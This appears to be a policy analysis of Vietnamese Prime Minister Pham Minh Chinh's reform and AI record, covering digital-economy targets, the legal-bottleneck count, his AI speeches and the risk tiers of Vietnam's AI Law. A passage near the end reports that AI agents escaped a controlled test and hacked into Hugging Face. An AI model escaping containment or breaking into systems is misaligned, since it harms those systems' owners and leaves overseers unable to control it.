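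Chinh followed up on his orders mainly through the steering committee. At its third meeting, on 20 July 2025, he again called institutional reform the "breakthrough of breakthroughs". Besides the 116 databases, he wanted a working group to help Vietnamese companies find and buy foreign technology firms with valuable intellectual property, and special terms to attract at least 100 top experts. He told ministries to cut processing times, compliance costs and business conditions (the requirements a company must meet to operate in certain trades) by at least 30 percent each within the year. He also asked for measures to raise the digital economy to 20 percent of GDP by December, according to VietnamPlus' *Science-technology must drive political apparatus efficiency, fuel economic growth*. The digital economy's share of GDP reached about 14 percent.

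On 18 December Chinh chaired a conference to review the first year of work on Resolution 57. Vietnam had doubled its international connection capacity since 2020, and its internet speeds were in the world's top 20. But 5G covered only 59 percent of the population, although he had asked for nationwide coverage in July, and citizens and companies completed only 36.8 percent of public service applications fully online. Chinh acknowledged missed targets, slow work on databases and a lack of money, with research spending "far below" 2 percent of GDP. He told ministries to finish 12 critical national databases and start using them immediately, according to *Prime Minister requests greater efforts to step up development of sci-tech, innovation* (Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2025).

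### The meeting of 25 February 2026

Chinh gave AI a larger role when the steering committee met for the first time in 2026, six weeks before he left office. He called for a breakthrough in the digital economy, with the data economy and AI as new pillars of growth that would be smarter and more sustainable than the old ones. He said data was a strategic resource and the foundation for the rest. The state news agency's report on the meeting, *PM calls for breakthrough in digital economy, anchored in data, AI* (VietnamPlus, 2026), gives an unusually frank account of how much was still missing.

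The unconnected and unfinished databases were among many problems. Many tasks were behind schedule, especially those left over from 2025. Digital infrastructure lagged behind the economy's needs, data protection and management were inadequate, and the country was short of specialists in AI, big data and cybersecurity. Ministries and provinces needed to coordinate better. Chinh described 2025 as a year of laying foundations and said 2026 had to be one of "breakthrough and acceleration".

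He then gave these orders:

- Three ministries were to draft the detailed rules for the laws on AI, digital transformation, cybersecurity and e-commerce, and have them take effect together with the laws.
- Officials were to set up ways to value and exchange data, speed up the key databases and bring National Data Centre No. 1 into operation.
- A national programme to train AI specialists was due in April.
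- 5G was to cover the whole country, and no village was to be without electricity.
- At least 3 percent of yearly state budget spending was to go to digital transformation.

He also told ministries and provinces to draw up detailed programmes with timetables, under the direction of To Lam and the relevant steering committees. He wanted to manage them by concrete output and by how satisfied citizens and businesses were, rather than by tasks completed. He ended by predicting that a self-reliant digital economy, powered by AI and data, would bring lasting growth and improve people's lives.

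Some of these orders came very late. The AI Law took effect four days after the meeting, which left officials almost no time to finish its detailed rules and avoid the legal gap Chinh had warned about. The data centre had already been listed as an achievement at the December conference, with the note that it "operated in 2025". Perhaps it had opened without yet providing its full service.

The 3 percent target was already in Resolution 57, where it covers science and innovation as well as digital transformation. To Lam had told the government to meet it in the 2025 budget, Khanh Phuong reported. Three percent for digital transformation alone would be a bigger commitment, but the news agency probably left science and innovation out of its description of the existing target.

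### Did he keep his promise for 2025?

Chinh told the National Assembly in May 2025 that the government was determined to remove institutional barriers to development "within this year", and called this "a major commitment".

The deadline came from the Party. On 30 April the Politburo had adopted Resolution 66 on law-making and enforcement, which aimed to basically resolve legal bottlenecks in 2025. On the same day it set up a committee to oversee the work, headed by To Lam, with Chinh as one of two deputies, according to Rajah & Tann's *Vietnam's New Era and Ongoing Legal and Judicial Reform*. Chinh later passed on To Lam's instruction to finish the job in 2025 and "no later", as reported in VietnamPlus' *Removing legal bottlenecks must not be delayed*. But Chinh's own term, "institutional barriers", covers more than defects in legal texts.

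The government measured progress by counting complaints about legal provisions. It collected 2,088, and ministries had to confirm which described real obstacles. They accepted 787 and rejected 1,300. The agencies responsible for many of the rules therefore helped decide which complaints about them to accept.

Work on the 787 was slow at first. By 15 October officials had fully resolved 57 of them, or 7.24 percent, and only seven of the 106 most urgent, according to Pháp luật và Phát triển's *Process all recommendations and institutional obstacles by 15 December* (2025). Ten weeks later, the Ministry of Justice reported 275 resolved and expected to reach 462, or 58.7 percent, by the end of the year, according to Phạm Đông's *Fully implement the regime with the law-making team* (2025).

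At a steering committee meeting on 17 January 2026, however, Chinh announced that Vietnam had "basically completed" the removal of legal bottlenecks in 2025, with 98.3 percent resolved. Neither *Removing more than 98% of bottlenecks caused by legal regulations in 2025* (Phạm Đông, 2026) nor *PM chairs 7th meeting of Steering committee for untangling knots* (VietnamPlus, 2026) explains what total the percentage is based on. If it is based on the 787 obstacles, officials had resolved about 774, some 500 more than on 25 December. It may instead be based on a longer list, because the committee reported at the same meeting that the government had reviewed and handled 3,093 issues since 2020 (Đại biểu Nhân dân, 2026).

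The number of resolved obstacles could jump by 500 in a few weeks if ministries could count an obstacle as "resolved" without amending the law in question. In November the deputy justice minister, Phan Chi Hieu, had said that ministries would handle the less urgent obstacles through special mechanisms and general amendments. His ministry was also preparing a government resolution on such mechanisms for the end of December. One resolution could settle hundreds of complaints on paper, so the 98.3 percent figure is weak evidence that companies or officials noticed a difference.

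In 2025 the government submitted 99 laws and resolutions to the National Assembly and issued 374 decrees. It also worked on Chinh's order to cut red tape, but results again lagged behind plans. Ministries had identified 2,371 of 6,974 business conditions (33.9 percent) for removal or simplification, which would have met his target. But *Breakthrough milestones in Lawmaking and Law Enforcement in 2025* (Bao Tram, 2026) also reports that 849 conditions, about 12 percent, had been reduced since the start of the year. The larger number probably includes cuts that ministries had proposed but not carried out, since Chinh ordered them on 21 December to list the measures still outstanding.

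On 10 April 2026, three days after replacing Chinh, Le Minh Hung told the assembly that 2026 would be the decisive year for dealing with longstanding institutional bottlenecks. He promised a full review of the legal system and action on thousands of stalled projects, much of it by the end of June, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Institutional bottlenecks must be fully resolved in 2026* (2026). In September, *Driving resolution for stalled real estate projects in Vietnam* (Vu, 2026) described another special resolution of the assembly, this time for projects held up by land irregularities.

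If the official count is accurate, Chinh may have met the Party's narrower target, but he did not keep his promise to remove the institutional barriers to development in 2025.

### More laws or better ones?

The World Bank supported much of Chinh's diagnosis. *Viet Nam 2045* (World Bank, 2025), published two months after his promise, argued that strong institutions were essential for the few countries that became rich quickly, and adopted the phrase "breakthrough of breakthroughs". But the report defines institutions much more broadly than Vietnamese officials usually do. Its six types of institution include the systems that provide roads, schools and hospitals, so the Party's other two breakthroughs, infrastructure and human resources, become partly institutional. This broad definition makes it easier to conclude that institutions are the main obstacle.

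The Bank was more doubtful about the remedy. "Institutional change is more than passing new laws," it wrote, because someone also has to apply the rules fairly and have a reason to do so. It recommended better public investment, more predictable regulation, a smaller and better-paid civil service, and more freedom for local governments. It also warned that interest groups can block such reforms. Some of the people who would have to remove the obstacles may benefit from them, which is a problem for Chinh's argument that the state can easily remove obstacles it created.

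Cung thought the way Vietnam makes laws was part of the problem. He wrote in a commentary for VietNamNet (2024) that the state drafts them behind closed doors without hearing everyone affected. He told Dinh Vu and Minh Hue that he had stopped commenting on drafts because new laws only created more bottlenecks. His example was the property market, where the assembly passed three laws at once without solving the problem, then tried to repair them with a law amending several others. He wanted to abolish some laws and bring business leaders and outside experts into the drafting.

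VietNamNet commentators Tu Giang and Lan Anh welcomed the frankness of To Lam and Chinh but found that the reforms did not live up to the slogans. They described a habit of patching the law with special resolutions and exemptions. Of the legal documents the state issued over five years, 32 percent had to be amended within two years of taking effect, according to Ministry of Justice data. Some 2,200 projects, worth about $235 billion, were stuck in legal difficulties.

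Both criticisms date from before the rapid law-making of late 2025, so neither covers Chinh's full record. But that law-making relied heavily on special mechanisms, a method that Tu Giang and Lan Anh had criticised and that Chinh had questioned in 2022. The chamber of commerce's survey, reported in June 2026, measured companies' experience more directly, and 38.18 percent of businesses in it said they still had to pay unofficial fees when applying for licences.

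## How did he weigh AI's risks against its benefits?

Chinh wanted fewer rules for most of the economy, but he also wanted new ones for AI. He explained why in Kuala Lumpur on 28 May 2025, in his fullest known exchange on AI.

### The Kuala Lumpur discussion

The discussion opened an economic forum for ASEAN and the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab states. The speakers discussed "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country adapts to its own language and culture so that the country does not depend entirely on American or Chinese models. Chinh appeared with the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and Peng Xiao, the head of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

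Chinh called AI development "not only an inevitable requirement but also a top strategic priority", according to VOV's *Vietnamese PM emphasises strategic role of AI at international forum in Malaysia* (2025). In VietnamPlus' *ASEAN Summit*, he describes AI as a top priority "for every country", not only for Vietnam. In October he used almost the same words about digital transformation, calling it "a strategic choice and top priority for every nation", according to the Ministry of Public Security's *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh calls on countries to take five strengthenings* (2025). "Top priority" was a stock phrase, so it is weak evidence that he ranked AI above other technologies.

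When he was then asked about AI's dangers, he said there was no need to be afraid and that countries should encourage AI to develop faster while keeping it open, safe and controllable, according to Thanh Hà's report in the newspaper Lao Dong. "We cannot allow AI to prevail against humans, to entirely replace humans," he said, as quoted in *Malaysia's prime minister thinks AI may need to operate independently* (Gordon, 2025). He also said people should not let AI take their jobs or their creativity.

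The quotation in Lao Dong has the same meaning, but the headline is "AI cannot completely eliminate human creativity", and the opening line has Chinh saying that AI "cannot beat humans". Both read as claims about what AI is unable to do, rather than what people must not allow it to do. This may be a translation error, since "cannot" in English can mean either. Gordon also quotes Chinh's next sentence, "we simply shall not allow" it, so Chinh clearly meant a prohibition.

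The two readings lead to different policies, because nobody would need to control AI if it were unable to replace people. Chinh argued that people invented AI, "not the other way around". That is a poor reason to think AI can't surpass us, since people have always built machines that outperform them, but it is a better reason to hold people responsible for what they build.

VOV left out Chinh's most specific worries, which were about jobs and creativity. The government's own news service left them out too. Kim Anh (2025), in *Prime Minister joins high-level discussion on artificial intelligence in Kuala Lumpur*, summarised the passage as a call for AI to serve humanity "without replacing or dominating humans".

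He was vaguer about how to keep control. According to VOVWorld's *Vietnam wants further AI cooperation, PM says* (2025), he wanted it done "in a safe, civilized and humane manner", with modern infrastructure, smart management and open institutions. Anwar made a bolder suggestion, that AI might need to operate outside national law, somewhat as embassies do.

Chinh also complained that countries with advanced technology restrict its transfer. He said Vietnam would develop faster with foreign technology, but "even if there is no transfer, we must still develop", and pressure would make the country try harder. According to Lao Dong, he added that a country that wants autonomy has to develop. He saw falling behind as a risk too, which helps explain why he never offered slower development as a way to reduce risk. But he preferred foreign help to self-reliance. In the same discussion he asked rich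 countries for cheap finance and technology, and Vietnam was counting on Nvidia for both chips and expertise.

### Proposals to BRICS and the G20

Less than six weeks later, Chinh took the same position at an expanded summit in Rio de Janeiro of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. In the third of his three proposals, he wanted AI to serve people instead of replacing them, and he asked BRICS to work with other international bodies on a system of global AI governance that would be fair, safe and open to all. He also proposed cooperation on digital infrastructure, efficient "green" data centres and training, according to VietnamPlus' *PM puts forth three important proposals at expanded BRICS summit* (2025).

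At the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025, he asked members to lead in setting "human-centred" standards for AI and to help developing countries build digital infrastructure, databases and the means to govern AI. VietnamPlus' *Vietnamese PM proposes three strategic priorities for fair and just future* reports that he also warned of "governance gaps", where technology develops faster than the rules for it. He said many developing countries lacked investment, technology and governance infrastructure, according to VOV's *Vietnam calls on G20 to set fair and transparent AI governance standards* (2025).

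The requests for help were more concrete than the proposals on safety. Poorer countries need data centres, databases and trained people, and donors can pay for all three. As reported, neither speech proposed a new institution, a test for dangerous systems or a limit on what companies may build. The G20 leaders agreed to focus on human rights, transparency, accountability and privacy, principles broad enough for governments with very different AI policies to accept.

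### The risks he named and the ones he left out

In these three speeches Chinh named the loss of jobs and creativity, the loss of human control, and unequal access to AI. He also said at the G20 that AI was creating huge demand for energy and minerals.

To a Vietnamese audience he talked more about crime. On 18 September 2025 he told a national conference on security that AI and other digital technology gave criminals new tools. He spoke of online fraud, data theft, cyberattacks, fake news and threats to privacy, according to Phạm's *Developing response scenarios to non-traditional security threats*. As part of his remedy, he wanted officials to use AI with big data and sensor networks to give early warning of threats and predict their effects. His emphasis on crime is unsurprising given his background in the security services.

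In the reported parts of these speeches, Chinh said people must not lose control of advanced AI systems, but he did not explain how that might happen. He also did not discuss AI-designed weapons, biased decisions by officials' software, or AI surveillance by the state there. He may have covered some of this elsewhere, or in passages that reporters cut.

His remarks on AI's risks also leave out children's use of AI, which became an issue after he left office. In November 2026 the new science minister, Vu Hai Quan, suggested that Vietnam should perhaps limit AI use by younger pupils, according to Đại Đoàn Kết's *Xem xét cấm học sinh nhỏ tuổi dùng AI* (2026).

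### How the AI Law sets the balance

Vietnam's AI Law follows a principle that VietNamNet translates as "managing for development". Chinh made a similar point on 8 September 2025, when he told a cabinet session on nine draft laws that legislation should be open yet manageable and should foster development, according to Đại biểu Nhân dân.

The Ministry of Science and Technology did most of the work on the law. The government assigned it the task in late August 2025, and the ministry rushed out a draft by late September, according to *Vietnam's draft AI law*, an analysis by the international law firm Baker McKenzie. The government submitted the bill to the National Assembly on 7 November with the document *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025). Nguyen Manh Hung, then the science minister, presented it to the deputies, who passed it on 10 December with 429 of 434 votes. As head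 of government, Chinh was responsible for commissioning and submitting the bill, but the ministry probably wrote the detailed rules.

The law sorts AI systems into three classes, according to the English text in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

- High-risk systems could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or the national interest. The authorities inspect them periodically.
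- Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content. The authorities rely on reports, random checks and outside assessments.
- Low-risk systems are all the others. The authorities check them mainly after an incident or a complaint.

Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use and must notify the ministry of any in the top two classes. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which is a check that the provider manages risks, controls data quality, keeps technical records and has designed the system so people can oversee it and intervene.

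The Prime Minister issues the list of high-risk systems and decides which of them need a certificate from an outside body. Providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own systems. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that only systems on the list would need any assessment, but the enacted text requires one for every high-risk system.

Chinh never used this power. The ministry opened a consultation on a draft list on 9 February 2026, while he was still in office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed the final version on 30 June, twelve weeks after Chinh left. It names 46 systems, 31 of them in transport, according to Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026).

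Many systems are on the high-risk list because they act without a person's approval. Examples in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) include surgical robots that change a treatment without confirmation from medical staff, and software that grants loans without a credit officer's consent. A bank could presumably take its software out of the high-risk class by having an officer approve each loan.

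The law does part of what Chinh asked for in Kuala Lumpur, addressing his worry about control much more directly than his worry about jobs. Under Article 4, AI must not replace "human authority and responsibility", and people must be able to intervene in its decisions. The law does not restrict companies' use of AI to replace workers.

The law also exempts AI used solely for the state's defence, security or cryptographic work, so it probably does not cover some of the surveillance that would most affect people's rights.

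The law supports AI development generously. It calls AI an important driver of growth, sets up a national AI fund and offers start-ups vouchers for computing power and data. Companies that test products under official supervision may be excused from some of the rules. Systems already in use when the law took effect have a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance, which are among the fields where errors can do the most damage. Regulators may still suspend a dangerous system at any time. But an organisation that uses a high-risk system must normally compensate anyone the system harms, even if the organisation followed every rule. It can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer.

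The ministry responsible for developing AI also regulates it. VietnamPlus reported that the drafters had dropped proposals for an independent national AI committee and left the ministry to coordinate oversight.

### Was the law too vague?

Lawyers at Baker McKenzie objected that the law borrowed many terms from the European Union's AI Act but often differed from it and left important points unclear. Companies still needed detailed criteria for the risk classes, procedures for conformity assessment, rules on labelling AI-made content and a threshold for reporting incidents. Foreign providers also needed to know what kind of presence in Vietnam they would need to have.

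The government had given its reasons when the law passed. According to VietnamPlus, the drafters avoided fixed lists of technologies and rigid classifications so that the law would not go out of date, and the Prime Minister could update the list of high-risk systems in "real time" without returning to the assembly. This is a good argument, given how fast AI changes, but it answers only part of the objection. Reporting thresholds and assessment procedures can be set without waiting for the next generation of AI. Vietnamese companies already found regulation hard to predict, and a list that one office can change at any time may make that worse.

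The government issued Decree 142, the first detailed guidance on the AI law, on 30 April 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). By then the law had been in force for two months without this guidance, despite Chinh's order in February. The list of high-risk systems did not take effect until 15 August.

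### The answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the government had to defend its approach against a new argument. Two months earlier, the American company OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, called on companies to slow down in improving their models to leave time for safeguards and outside evaluation. Four days later the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed working with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom to evaluate models and give early warning of danger.

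The Ministry of Science and Technology told reporters on 30 September that Vietnam would keep using AI's benefits while strengthening governance in line with the risks, an approach it called similar to the EU's, according to Việt Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026). The ministry's research institute for digital technology added that one incident did not prove that AI in general had "spiraled out of human control".

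Chinh had said much the same in Kuala Lumpur, so his balance between AI's risks and benefits continued after he left office, at least as official policy. By then it also had a legal basis that did not depend on who was prime minister. The institute cited the AI Law and a national ethics framework in support.

However, the institute answered a question about control partly with a point about liability. It said that "legal liability does not shift to the machine", no matter how autonomous a system becomes, and that developers, providers and users keep their obligations. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it does not give them a way to stop a system that has already escaped a test.
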